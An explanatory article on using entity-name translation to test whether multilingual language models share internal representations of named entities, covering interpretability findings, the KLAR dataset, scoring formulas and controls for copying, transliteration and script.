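# Entity translation as a test of whether language models share representations of named entities across languages

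## What a shared entity representation is and why translation might reveal one

Entity translation means translating the name of a particular person, place, organisation, language or work. Researchers use it to study language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text in many languages. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a prompt that pairs フランス with "France", セルビア with "Serbia" and イタリア with "Italy", then ends with イギリス alone. The correct continuation is "United Kingdom".

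A model that correctly translates イギリス as "United Kingdom" may link both names to a single internal representation of the country. Or it may have learned only that the two strings go together. If the names share a representation, the model should be able to use what it learned about the United Kingdom from English text to answer questions in Japanese. Learning only that the strings go together doesn't ensure this.

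### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. For each token it holds a hidden state, a list of numbers (a vector). Each of the model's layers in turn adds a vector to this hidden state, computed from the states of that token and all the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Much of the early work relies on Meta's Llama 2 family, whose largest model has 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

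In studies of factual knowledge, each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Factual recall means answering a question about such a triple using only what the model learned in training.

Three tools for examining hidden states recur in this research. The logit lens takes a state from a middle layer and applies the scoring step that normally follows only the last layer, which shows the words that state would favour if the computation stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from hidden states, such as whether two names belong to the same person. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into a run on a different prompt to see how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Separating Tongue from Thought* that only patching tests cause and effect.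 A probe or a logit lens can detect information in a state even if the model never uses that information.

### The three-stage account

The idea that a model has a shared representation for names from different languages goes back, in its current form, to *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They gave Llama 2 models translation prompts, such as French "fleur" into Chinese, where the answer is 花, and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, no word stood out in layers 1 to 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word ("flower") was more probable than the Chinese one, although the prompt didn't ask for English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

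Wendler and colleagues interpret these phases as an input space, a concept space and an output space. Most of each middle-layer state pointed in directions with no bearing on the next token, so they described the middle as a space of concepts closer to English than to other languages, rather than concluding that the model translates into English and then starts again. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text.

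For a Japanese question about the capital of France, the account runs as follows.

1. *Input mapping.* The model turns the tokens of フランス into a state that stands for France in the common space.
2. *Processing.* It combines that state with the relation "capital" and arrives at a state that stands for Paris.
3. *Conversion.* In the late layers it turns that state into the Japanese word パリ.

Factual recall involves input mapping, finding a fact, and conversion. Translating イギリス requires only the first and last of these steps. Liu and colleagues build on this analogy between translation and recall. They set aside failures of processing, where the model never learned the fact.

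Even in theory, entity translation is a slightly imperfect test of the mappings used in factual recall. In recall, the subject is the input and the object is the output, so a model can answer a question about France with パリ (Paris) without having to write "France". Translating a subject therefore tests the input mapping that recall uses, but it also requires writing the subject in another language, which recall does not. Translating an object tests the right output mapping but also requires the model to read the object as input. Liu and colleagues translate both.

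Later work has divided the stages more finely. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, traced factual recall through the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 2 model. They found that it processes the relation around layer 9, the object from layer 12, and the output language from layer 28. When the output language enters depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues found that in translation, the same model determines the output language before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found that in factual recall the relation comes before the language.

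*Separating Syntax from Language* (late 2026) reports that word order is settled even before the language. When Llama 3 8B translated phrases such as "the green car", patching changed the word order from layer 14, the language from layer 17 and the concept from layer 19. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (late 2026), Qian and Scherrer worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 4B (34 layers). They found a default signal for English at layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English language only at layer 24. These orderings do not fully agree, perhaps partly because a state can carry the instruction to answer in Italian well before the model has formed an Italian word.

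The role of English in the middle layers is less certain than the 2024 results suggested. *Separating Syntax from Language* found no English signal in the middle layers of mGPT, a small model with a balanced training mix. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared ways of identifying the language of a hidden state and found that they disagree systematically. The plain logit lens shows more English than a method based on where the states lie relative to one another. The three-stage account doesn't require the common space to be English, though, only that an entity's names in different languages arrive at the same place.

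This seems to happen early in training. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 snapshots of EuroLLM, a model for mainly European languages, taken during training. The shared space was already present in the early snapshots, but how well each language connected to it depended on that language's share of the training text. A language can also connect well on the input side and badly on the output side, which matters for a test that uses both.

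### Three senses of "shared"

Researchers who call a representation shared may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

The least demanding standard for a shared representation is similarity, meaning that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues compared the hidden states that a model forms for the same factual question in English and in another language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers, both in Llama 2 and in BLOOM, a model with a more even mix of languages. This is limited evidence about entities, because the similarity was measured at the final token and every question ended with some version of "The answer is:". In Llama 2, questions that shared a relation but not an entity, such as those about the capitals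 of Canada and Spain, scored almost as high until about layer 12. Only the gap that opens after that layer relates to the particular answer.

Interchangeability requires more than similar vectors. A state that the model formed from an entity's name in one language must have the same effect as a state formed from its name in another, and activation patching can test this. Körner and colleagues illustrate the idea with the concept "mill". They average the states from runs that translate it from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian, then insert the average into a run that should translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model now writes "moulin", its French output is drawing on a representation that came from neither Estonian nor French. A shared representation in the strict sense needs this property, because it must stand for the same entity whichever language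 named it, and the model must use it in the same way.

The third property, and the one a user notices, is that the model can recall the same facts from either name. For example, it names Paris as the capital whether the question says "France" or フランス. A model can do this without a shared representation, because it may learn a fact separately from Japanese and English text. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for the few facts that their models recalled correctly in two languages without translating either entity correctly.

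Evidence suggests that models often use the same mechanisms to recall facts in different languages. Fierro and colleagues took the last-token state from an English question and patched it into a question in another language. The model then applied the English question's relation to the other question's subject, which suggests that the representations of subjects and relations are largely language-independent. They tested only facts that the models already recalled correctly, so their result describes only successful recall.

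### From a correct translation to a shared representation

The inference being tested has two steps. The first is that a model that translates entity names correctly between two languages has a shared representation of those entities. The second is that a model with a shared representation will give the same facts in both languages. Liu and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they use translation accuracy as a "proxy" for alignment between entities. The link to facts can be measured across many models. More measurement of the same kind cannot establish the link from translation to representation, because a model can translate correctly without a shared representation and can fail to translate despite having one.

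#### Correct translations without a shared entity

The simplest way for a model to get undeserved credit for translating a name is to copy it. Many names are spelled the same in several languages, so a model that repeats the French "Paris" has also given the correct English translation. Models do copy words they should translate. Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM rendered the French words "coin", "course" and "tour" as the identical English words instead of "corner", "racing" and "tower". These copies are scored as errors, but a copied name is often scored as correct.

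*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism behind this. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. One set of them copies token by token, and a largely separate set copies the meaning of whole words. In Llama 2, disabling the meaning heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying intact. Disabling the token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense strings but not translation. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention, since either set of heads can do it. The same is presumably true of a name spelled the same way in both languages, in which case the output doesn't show which set copied it.

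A model can also translate some names by converting their spelling. フランス reads *furansu*, セルビア reads *serubia* and イタリア reads *itaria*, so a model that has learned the sound values of Japanese characters could get close to all three English names without knowing what they refer to. This would not work for イギリス, which reads *igirisu*, so the example in Liu and colleagues' prompt is a good test item, while the three solved pairs above it would be poor ones.

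Memorised pairs are harder to exclude, because they would also let a model translate イギリス. Dumas and colleagues compared two hypotheses. In the first, the model represents a concept independently of language and then expresses it in the required language. In the second, concept and language are always entangled, and the model solves a separate mapping problem for each pair of languages. Their patching experiments favour the first hypothesis, but they used common words. A rare surname or film title may have occurred in far fewer contexts, and a model could plausibly know "book" as a concept while knowing the film title only as part of a memorised pair.

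#### Failed translations with a shared entity

Low scores can also mislead, because a model has to write the name as well as identify the entity. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, estimated how often failures come from the writing step. They had two models translate 400 words across 108 language pairs and used the logit lens to see what the middle layers would have answered. They attributed a failure to the writing step if an earlier layer had produced the right word in any language other than the source. By this measure, the writing step caused more than half of failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya 23, a model built for many languages, and in 78% for Llama 3.1. It caused 91% of Llama 3.1's failures from Spanish into Marathi. The criterion is generous, since one correct word in one layer is enough. Even so, a low score into a language with little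 training text is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave models two names, such as a person's usual name and an alias, and asked whether they belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of true pairs when both names were in Latin script, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Yet a linear probe trained only on the model's internal states for Latin-script pairs could distinguish matching from non-matching Devanagari pairs with 92.5% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair). Comparing spellings worked equally well at first, but fell to 79.6% when the researchers chose non-matching names that looked more alike, while the probe still reached 90.8%. So the model's internal states contained information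 about identity, beyond similar spelling, that its answers did not reflect.

Recalling a fact also involves converting the answer into the output language, and this step can fail in the same way. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "Ottawa" appears in Llama 2's middle layers when it answers a Chinese question about the capital of Canada, but the model writes the Chinese for "Toronto". *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that translation and recall share the conversion step only in part, so a model can pass a translation test on a name and still fail to produce that name as the answer to a question. Llama-3.2-3B translated 56.1% of answers correctly from English but recalled only 21.3% of the facts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because recall also requires finding the fact. But even when the correct English answer had already formed inside the model, it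 reached the output language in only 39.6% of cases. Both tasks used layers 22 to 27 for the conversion, but the similarity between their patterns of neuron activity averaged only about 0.5.

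## Building the test: entities, prompts and scoring

Liu and colleagues took the entity names from KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts, each given in 17 languages. The languages come from eight families, use eight scripts and form 136 pairs. For every fact and language pair, each model translated the subject and the object in both directions, which makes four translations per fact and pair, or about 1.4 million per model. They tested 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, three sizes each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. All 12 are base models, which continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions.

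Each prompt contains three solved examples from other facts in the dataset and ends with the name to translate. The model's free-form answer counts as correct if it contains the full target name anywhere.

### The formulas

Let *N* be the number of facts, and *a* and *b* two languages. For fact *i*, let *S* be 1 if the model receives the subject's name in language *a* and its output contains the subject's name in language *b*. Otherwise *S* is 0. Let *O* be the same for the object. The three accuracies for one direction are then:

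$$\text{Subject accuracy}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(a \to b)$$

$$\text{Object accuracy}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} O_i(a \to b)$$

$$\text{Joint accuracy}(a \to b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(a \to b)\, O_i(a \to b)$$

The product in the last formula is 1 only if the model translates both names of the fact correctly. The translation score for a language pair is the average of the two directions. For subjects it is:

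$$\text{Subject score}(a, b) = \frac{\text{Subject accuracy}(a \to b) + \text{Subject accuracy}(b \to a)}{2}$$

The object and joint scores follow the same pattern.

Suppose a model translates between English and another language, and the test consists of five facts about invented places and people. In the table, 1 marks a correct translation and 0 a wrong one.

| Fact | Subject into English | Object into English | Subject from English | Object from English |
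|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Orvania, capital, Tessel) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (Kelmar, capital, Anwick) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (Northern Isles, official language, Orvanian) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (Sulia, official language, Orvanian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (Lena Marsk, place of birth, Tessel) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model translates four of five subjects (0.8) and four of five objects (0.8) correctly into English, and gets both names right for three of the five facts (0.6). It scores 0.6 for subjects, 0.4 for objects and 0.2 for both when translating from English. Averaging the two directions gives a subject score of 0.7, an object score of 0.6 and a joint score of 0.4.

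Joint accuracy has to be counted separately because subject and object accuracy don't determine it. If both are 0.8, joint accuracy could be anywhere from 0.6, when the failures fall on different facts, to 0.8, when they fall on the same facts. Averaging also hides differences between directions. This model's object score of 0.6 is the average of 0.8 into English and 0.4 out of it, and a model that scored 0.6 in both directions would get the same average. The two directions are worth reporting separately because many failures lie in writing a name rather than in identifying the entity.

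Liu and colleagues use a much looser measure for individual facts, calling a fact "aligned" if at least one of its four translations succeeds. By that standard all five invented facts are aligned, including the one about the Northern Isles, a name the model never translates correctly. A model can therefore have nearly all its facts aligned but only a modest joint score.

### How KLAR was made and what it contains

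Wang and colleagues based KLAR on BMLAMA17, a 2023 dataset of parallel facts, and aimed to fix two problems with that dataset. Many BMLAMA17 sentences have the object in the middle, which doesn't suit a model that writes from left to right. Many of its relations also have several correct answers. For example, most countries border more than one other country.

BMLAMA17 doesn't label its relations, so Wang and colleagues grouped sentences with identical wording and had GPT-3.5 match each group to a relation in Wikidata, the database that supplies Wikipedia with structured facts. This gave 42 relations. GPT-3.5 then wrote five English questions for each relation, worded so that the answer comes last, and translated them into the other 16 languages. The researchers checked the English questions by hand, reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese ones, and checked the rest by translating them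 back. They then dropped relations with several correct answers or fewer than 30 facts, which left 20.

These checks concerned the wording of the questions. A translation test uses only the names, which come from BMLAMA17.

A few relations that can have more than one answer also survived, such as the languages a person speaks. *KAMEL*, a 2022 dataset for the same kind of research, gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks English and Indonesian. If the answer key lists only English, a model that answers "Indonesian" gets no credit. An incomplete key lowers the factual recall scores that researchers compare with translation scores, but it doesn't affect the translation scores themselves, because "Indonesian" has the same translation whoever speaks it.

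It matters more that about four in five of the objects in KLAR's 2,619 facts are languages or places. The object is a language in 944 facts (36%): 602 (23%) are about official languages, 130 about native languages, 108 about the original languages of works and 104 about the languages people speak. Another 548 facts link a capital to its country or region, and 212 have one of at most seven continents as their object. About one in ten objects is a profession, a musical instrument or a field of work, which aren't named entities. A model could do well on KLAR's objects and still be poor at translating the names of people, companies or films.

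#### Counting each name once

Because the same few languages are official in many places, their names strongly affect the object score. If "French" were the object of 60 facts, a model that couldn't write the Korean word for French would lose 2.3 percentage points, but it would lose only 0.04 points for failing on a city that occurs once. Subjects repeat too, since one country can appear in separate facts about its capital, continent and official language.

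The simplest remedy is to count each distinct name once. The five objects in the invented test have only three distinct names: Tessel, Anwick and Orvanian. The model translates two of the three into English and one from English, so its object score drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Giving each occurrence a weight of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of times the name occurs, has the same effect. The weighted version is more convenient when the model gets a name right with one set of examples and wrong with another.

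Counting each name once measures how many names a model can translate. Counting by fact, which repeats some names, is defensible for predicting recall on KLAR's own facts, because the recall score contains the same repetitions. Reporting both scores shows whether a result depends on a few language names. Because names repeat, the 2,619 facts amount to fewer than 2,619 independent tests under either method. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling names, along with all the facts in which they occur, rather than individual facts.

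Another option is to give each relation equal weight, as Wang and colleagues do when they average recall. Their results for Llama 2 range from 36% for professions to 94% for manufacturers, with an average of 71.5%. Weighting the same results by number of facts gives about 73%, so for that model the large share of facts about official languages barely affects the average. The effect could be larger for a single language pair, where failure on one common language name affects many facts.

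### Other sources of names

Anyone who wants more people, organisations or works than KLAR offers will probably start with Wikidata, which gives each entity one main label per language and any number of aliases. *ParaNames 1.0* (Sälevä and Lignos, 2024) contains 140 million of these labels, covering 16.8 million people, places and organisations in more than 400 languages. It has no categories for languages or for works such as books and films.

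Sälevä and Lignos kept only the main labels, because many aliases are too loose to serve as translations. Ruth Bader Ginsburg's aliases include "Notorious RBG", and Donald Trump's include "John Barron", a pseudonym. They also had to clean up the main labels. Some were in the wrong script, such as a Russian label that read "Canada", so they removed every name not written mainly in a script that its language uses. Others had extra information in brackets in one language but not in another. The boxer Wang Lina is "Wang Lina (boxer)" in English and "Wang Lina" in Spanish. They deleted the bracketed text, although it may be all that distinguishes two people with the same name.

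Filtering by script doesn't catch English labels that stand in for missing local ones in languages that use the Latin alphabet. A Finnish entry labelled "United Kingdom" would pass the filter, although the Finnish name is *Yhdistynyt kuningaskunta*. Deleting every label that matches the English one would remove correct labels too, because Finnish uses "New York" and "Colorado" unchanged, while it changes California to *Kalifornia* and North Carolina to *Pohjois-Carolina*. If an incorrect English label stays in the test, a model that copies the English name gets credit and a model that writes the correct Finnish name is marked wrong.

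XC-Translate, the dataset for a 2025 competition in translating sentences that contain names, relies on people instead. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, selected entities for which both the English name and its literal translation share less than half their characters with the actual name in French, German, Italian and Spanish. *The Catcher in the Rye*, for instance, is *Il giovane Holden* in Italian and *L'attrape-cœurs* in French. GPT-4 wrote a short English question about each entity. At least three native speakers translated each question into each of ten languages, a reviewer checked every translation, and the translators listed every acceptable name for the entity in that sentence. The dataset contains more than 50,000 English questions with over 100,000 translations.

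This is better evidence of what speakers call things than a database label. But XC-Translate runs only from English into other languages, so it can't be used to average scores over both directions. It also contains names chosen to be difficult, many of them titles of books, films and artworks, so a low score on it isn't comparable with a low score on KLAR's countries. Because the selection rule was based only on European languages, some of the Japanese or Korean names may still just imitate the sound of the English.

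The competition results give a rough idea of how often Wikidata and human translators disagree. Chen (2025), in *pingan-team at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, describes the winning system, which looked up each entity's name in Wikidata and put it in the prompt. The model's translations contained an acceptable name only 89.1% of the time on average, with 93.0% in Italian and 81.3% in Traditional Chinese. Chen attributes this limit to entities with no label in the target language and to labels that differ from the translators' choices. Chinese is particularly difficult because Wikidata stores its names under several codes, including separate ones for Taiwan, traditional characters and Cantonese. Labels don't explain all of the missing 11%, since Conia and colleagues found that models sometimes translated a name literally instead of using the one supplied, or failed to fit the supplied name into the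 sentence.

More recent datasets differ widely in how carefully their makers checked the names. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test in 12 languages, built from 58,807 of 100,113 candidate facts from Wikidata. The researchers audited every answer label and used a language model to help review each test item in every language. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) created the IndicKLAR dataset by extending KLAR to 18 Indian languages with Google Translate. Native speakers of 11 of the languages checked the question templates, but not each name inserted into them.

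An entity translation test built on IndicKLAR would therefore partly measure agreement with Google Translate, which may not be a good standard for names. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate KLAR's questions into English, had Llama 2 answer them, and translated the answers back. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 53.9%, and they concluded that translation software struggles with entities. Some of those answers may have been valid names that didn't match the answer key, but such mismatches are just as much of a problem when the key itself is machine-translated.

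### Scoring the answer

Many earlier studies of factual recall checked only the first token of the answer. This takes little compute because the model generates only one token, but different names can start with the same token. If a tokeniser splits both "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" after "Ant", a model that is about to answer "Antananarivo" is marked correct when the right answer is "Antwerp". Wang and colleagues found a case of this in BLOOM. When they asked it in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), and the two names share their first token.

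The rules that use more of the answer fail in different ways. The table shows how four rules score the same answers, assuming the tokeniser splits the first two names after "Ant".

| Correct name | Model's answer | Same first token | One begins with the other | Answer contains the name | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | Antananarivo | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| South Korea | South | pass | pass | fail | fail |
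| Niger | Nigeria | depends on the tokens | pass | pass | fail |
| United Kingdom | the United Kingdom | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| United Kingdom | UK | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Liu and colleagues use the "contains" rule. It correctly accepts answers with added articles, full stops or short introductions, but it also accepts "Nigeria" when the answer is "Niger", and "Papua New Guinea" when the answer is "Guinea". Long outputs make false passes more likely. After three examples in a fixed format, a base model tends to continue the list with new names to translate, and the target name may be among them. Cutting the output at the first line break prevents this, but it doesn't help when a model gives several guesses on one line.

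Mazumder and colleagues count an answer as correct if it begins with the correct name or the correct name begins with it, ignoring capitals. They stop the model after ten tokens. A long name in an Indian script may need more than that, but the rule still gives credit for the part the model wrote. However, the rule also accepts "South" for both South Korea and South Africa, and it rejects any answer that begins with "It is", even if the correct name follows.

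#### Several correct names

Exact matching avoids most false passes but rejects many good answers. Japanese has at least two everyday names for the United Kingdom, イギリス and 英国. If the answer key lists only the first, a model that writes the second fails under every rule in the table. Exact matching rejects more good answers in languages with more spelling variants, so a low score for one language may reflect the variety of names and spellings in use.

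The usual solution is a list of acceptable names for each entity. Conia and colleagues define their measure, M-ETA, in this way:

$$\text{M-ETA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(e_i \in E_i)$$

Here *e* is the name the model used for entity *i*, *E* is the set of acceptable names for that entity, and the term inside the sum is 1 if *e* is in *E* and 0 otherwise. The measure's accuracy depends on these sets. Filling them automatically from Wikidata would let "John Barron" pass as a translation of "Donald Trump", but having native speakers write them is expensive.

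General measures of translation quality are no substitute for checking the names themselves. The competition also used COMET, a neural network that rates a translation by comparing it with human ones, but a fluent sentence with the wrong film title loses very little on COMET. One system based on GPT-4o scored 91.7 on COMET and got 45.3% of the names right, while another system scored 91.8 and got 77.1% right.

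A single answer key also complicates the comparison with factual recall. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same string is the correct answer in both the translation test and the factual question. If that string is イギリス, a model that ranks 英国 higher would fail both, whatever it knows about the country. Such labels can make the two scores correlate for reasons unrelated to shared representations. Accepting aliases in both tests reduces this effect.

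#### Grammatical forms and wrong languages

In many languages, names change form inside sentences. In Russian, Paris is Париж and "in Paris" is в Париже, which contains the basic form and so passes the "contains" rule. Moscow is Москва, but "in Moscow" is в Москве, which fails. A bare list of names avoids most of this problem because the model sees and writes only basic forms. With whole sentences, the answer key has to include the forms the sentence requires, and Conia and colleagues asked their translators to provide these. Italian doesn't change the name itself, but it merges "of" and "the" into one word. In an example from SapienzaNLP, the research group that hosts the competition's website, "of the White Queen" becomes *della Regina Bianca*. If the key includes the article, as in *la Regina Bianca*, this translation still passes because *della* ends in *la*. But "of the United Kingdom"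 is *del Regno Unito*, which doesn't contain *il Regno Unito*, so a correct translation would fail.

A model may also give the right name in the wrong language, for example "Germany" when the prompt asks for Korean. This is an error in a translation test, but it differs from answering with the Korean name for Austria, because the model has apparently identified the entity and failed to name it in the requested language. Recording such answers separately takes little effort and helps show which step failed. Differences in script also need handling. KLAR's Chinese names use simplified characters, so a model that writes Germany as 德國 instead of 德国 fails unless the tester first converts one form to the other, as Chen did with Wikidata's names.

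#### Human checks

No automatic rule removes all these errors, but a small human check can estimate how much they affect the score. Suppose the rule accepts 60% of a model's answers in one language. A native speaker looks at 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, and finds that 97 of the accepted answers and 15 of the rejected ones are correct. The corrected score is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.15, or about 64%. Each language needs its own check, because the errors caused by Russian grammar can't be used to estimate those caused by Japanese synonyms. Language models can do some of the checking, but they also make mistakes. The GPT-4o judge that von Rad and colleagues used to vet their questions agreed with human annotators 91% of the time.

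A multiple-choice test would avoid the matching problem, but it measures an easier skill, because the model only has to recognise the name. Scores on the two formats can even move in opposite directions. One training method that von Rad and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B raised its accuracy on multiple-choice factual questions by 5.2 points in widely used languages. On KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the languages covered by the training.

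### Writing the prompt

A base model needs examples because the prompt contains no instruction to translate. The three pairs in Liu and colleagues' prompt establish the task, the direction and the format. They also hint at the category of the next name. フランス, セルビア and イタリア are all countries, which suggests that イギリス is one too. This hint is usually far from enough to give the answer, but a model can sometimes guess correctly when the category is small. If the three examples are continents, only four others remain, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

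Examples can also contain the answer. In KLAR, this can happen even when the examples come from other facts, because different facts share the same names. If a tenth of the facts had "French" as their object, three examples drawn at random would include "French" at least once in 27% of prompts (1 − 0.9³), and the model could copy the translation from the example. A tester should therefore exclude any example that contains the tested entity, not just examples drawn from the same fact. Sälevä and Lignos took a similar precaution when they trained a translation model on ParaNames. They assigned each entity, with its names in all languages, to either the training data or the test data, so that no English name in the test would have appeared in training. Related names, such as "North Korea" as an example for "South Korea", are harder to screen out automatically.

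The choice of examples can change the result for an individual name, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several random sets and report the spread. This matters most when the difference between two models or two languages is small.

#### Names that need context

Some names have more than one translation because they belong to more than one entity. "Georgia" is Грузия in Russian if it means the country and Джорджия if it means the US state. Three examples in the prompt would show which is meant if they were all countries or all states. A mixture would not, so the score would depend on chance if only one translation were marked correct.

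XC-Translate deals with this by putting each name in a question of fewer than 25 words, such as "Is The Catcher in the Rye a book?". Conia and colleagues chose questions over statements because GPT-4 might have stated something false, while a question makes no claim. The question resolves most ambiguities, but it brings back the problems with grammatical forms and requires the scorer to find the name within a longer output. It can also reveal too much. Mentioning Tbilisi would identify Georgia as the country, but it would also put the capital in the prompt, which would spoil the next test if that test asks for the capital. A short description such as "Georgia (country)" reveals less and keeps the answer to a single name. For names with only one plausible meaning, the bare list is still the cleaner test.

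#### Base models and chat models

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, don't need examples to understand the task, but they tend to add text that nobody asked for. Chen found that Qwen2.5-72B sometimes wrote a first attempt that mixed Chinese and English, then a note explaining its choice of words, then a proper translation. The "contains" rule would accept this output if any of the drafts included the right name, while exact matching would reject it. Chen's program kept the last line that contained the name, although in rare cases the valid translation was in the line before. A ten-token limit, like the one Mazumder and colleagues set, would have cut off the final translation.

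Mazumder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models in their chat format, with three examples in English, whereas Liu and colleagues gave base models examples in the languages concerned. English examples may encourage a model to answer in English, which both scoring rules count as wrong in most languages. So even where the two studies use the same facts and models of similar size, a difference between their scores could come from the prompt, the instruction tuning or the scoring rule. A researcher has to hold all three constant to measure the effect of a model's size or its mix of training languages.

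## Controlling for copying, spelling, script and tokenisation

Even with well-chosen names and a fair scoring rule, a model can score well on a translation test by copying names or converting their spelling. It may also fail on an entity it has learned about because the name is in a script it handles badly or because its tokeniser breaks the name into many pieces.

### Identical, sound-related and unrelated names

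Identical names have the same spelling in both languages, like "Paris" in English and French. Sound-related names are versions of one original, like "Serbia" and セルビア (*serubia*). Unrelated names have different origins, like Germany, *Deutschland* and *Allemagne*. A model can translate identical names by copying them and many sound-related names by applying spelling rules, but it can translate unrelated names only if it has learned which name goes with which.

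Whether two names are related depends on the languages as well as the entity. Among KLAR's languages, Russian (Германия), Greek and Hebrew use a name related to "Germany". The French name is related to those in Spanish, Catalan, Turkish, Arabic and Persian. Dutch *Duitsland* and Japanese ドイツ (*doitsu*) are related to *Deutschland*, while Hungarian *Németország* and Ukrainian Німеччина (*Nimechchyna*) share a fourth origin. The French name is therefore related to the Arabic one, which is in a different script, but not to the English one, which is in the same script. Because script and language family don't reliably show which names are related, the names themselves have to be compared.

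Suppose a model translates 100 names between two languages, with these results:

| Type of name pair | Names | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Sound-related | 25 | 60% | 15 |
| Unrelated | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| All | 100 | 75% | 75 |

The overall score is 75%, although the model gets only 3 of the 15 unrelated names right. Without the identical names, its accuracy is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The mix of name types also affects comparisons between languages. If another language pair had 20 identical, 40 sound-related and 40 unrelated names, a model with exactly the same accuracy on each type would score 51%, and the 24-point difference would come entirely from the mix of names.

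This could affect the correlations that Liu and colleagues report, which they calculate over all 136 language pairs. Eight of their 17 languages use the Latin alphabet, which gives 28 pairs with many identical names. Arabic–Persian and Russian–Ukrainian also share a script, for a total of 30. In these pairs the correct answer to a factual question is often the same string in both languages, so shared spelling can raise both the consistency and translation scores. Repeating the calculation on the other 106 pairs would remove most of this effect, although a few names would still be identical, such as 中国 (China) in Chinese and Japanese.

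### A procedure for separating these skills

1. Score a program that returns every source name unchanged. In the example it gets 60%, so the model beats it by only 15 points. Count, too, how often the model copies a name that should change, such as *Londres* when translating into English. If it does this often, it is probably copying the identical names as well.
2. Score a program that converts spelling from one language or script to the other without a list of entities to consult.
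3. Write both names in the Latin alphabet and measure how different they look.
4. Have the model translate invented names, which it can convert only by spelling rules.
5. Count the tokens in each name in both languages, using the tokeniser of the model under test.
6. Report accuracy separately for identical, sound-related and unrelated names, or estimate the effect of each property with a regression.

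The usual measure of difference is edit distance, the fewest letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer name gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Names | Latin spelling | Edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, セルビア | serbia, serubia | 1 | 0.14 |
| Germany, Германия | germany, germaniya | 2 | 0.22 |
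| France, フランス | france, furansu | 3 | 0.43 |
| Italy, イタリア | italy, itaria | 3 | 0.50 |
| Germany, *Allemagne* | germany, allemagne | 6 | 0.67 |
| United Kingdom, イギリス | united kingdom, igirisu | 12 | 0.86 |

A cut-off of 0.6 would sort these six pairs correctly, but a person should check the cases near any cut-off. Germany and *Allemagne* share four letters in the same order by chance. Pairs like "South Korea" and Spanish *Corea del Sur* combine a sound-related name with an ordinary word that the model has to translate, so they may need a separate group. The conversion to Latin letters can also go wrong, as when a converter that reads Chinese characters as Mandarin turns 東京, the Japanese name for Tokyo, into *Dongjing*.

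#### How good should the spelling program be?

A program that replaces characters one by one is easy to write, but it is a weak baseline. Gopal and colleagues applied five automatic schemes to names in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. The results matched the usual Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names. "Indira Gandhi" became *imdira gamdhi*, and "George Eliot" became *jorja iliyata*, partly because the scheme wrote out vowels that Marathi speakers don't pronounce. A language model's training data contains enough English names for it to do better than this without any information about George Eliot, so a higher score than these schemes is little evidence that it recognises the entity. A small network trained to convert the names of other entities would be a fairer baseline.

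Invented names test how well a language model can work out a spelling without knowing the name. If a model correctly converts 60% of real names that sound similar across the two languages and 50% of invented ones, knowledge of the particular names probably accounts for about ten percentage points. The invented names must resemble the real ones in length and origin, and the answer key should accept every reasonable spelling, since invented names have no established spelling.

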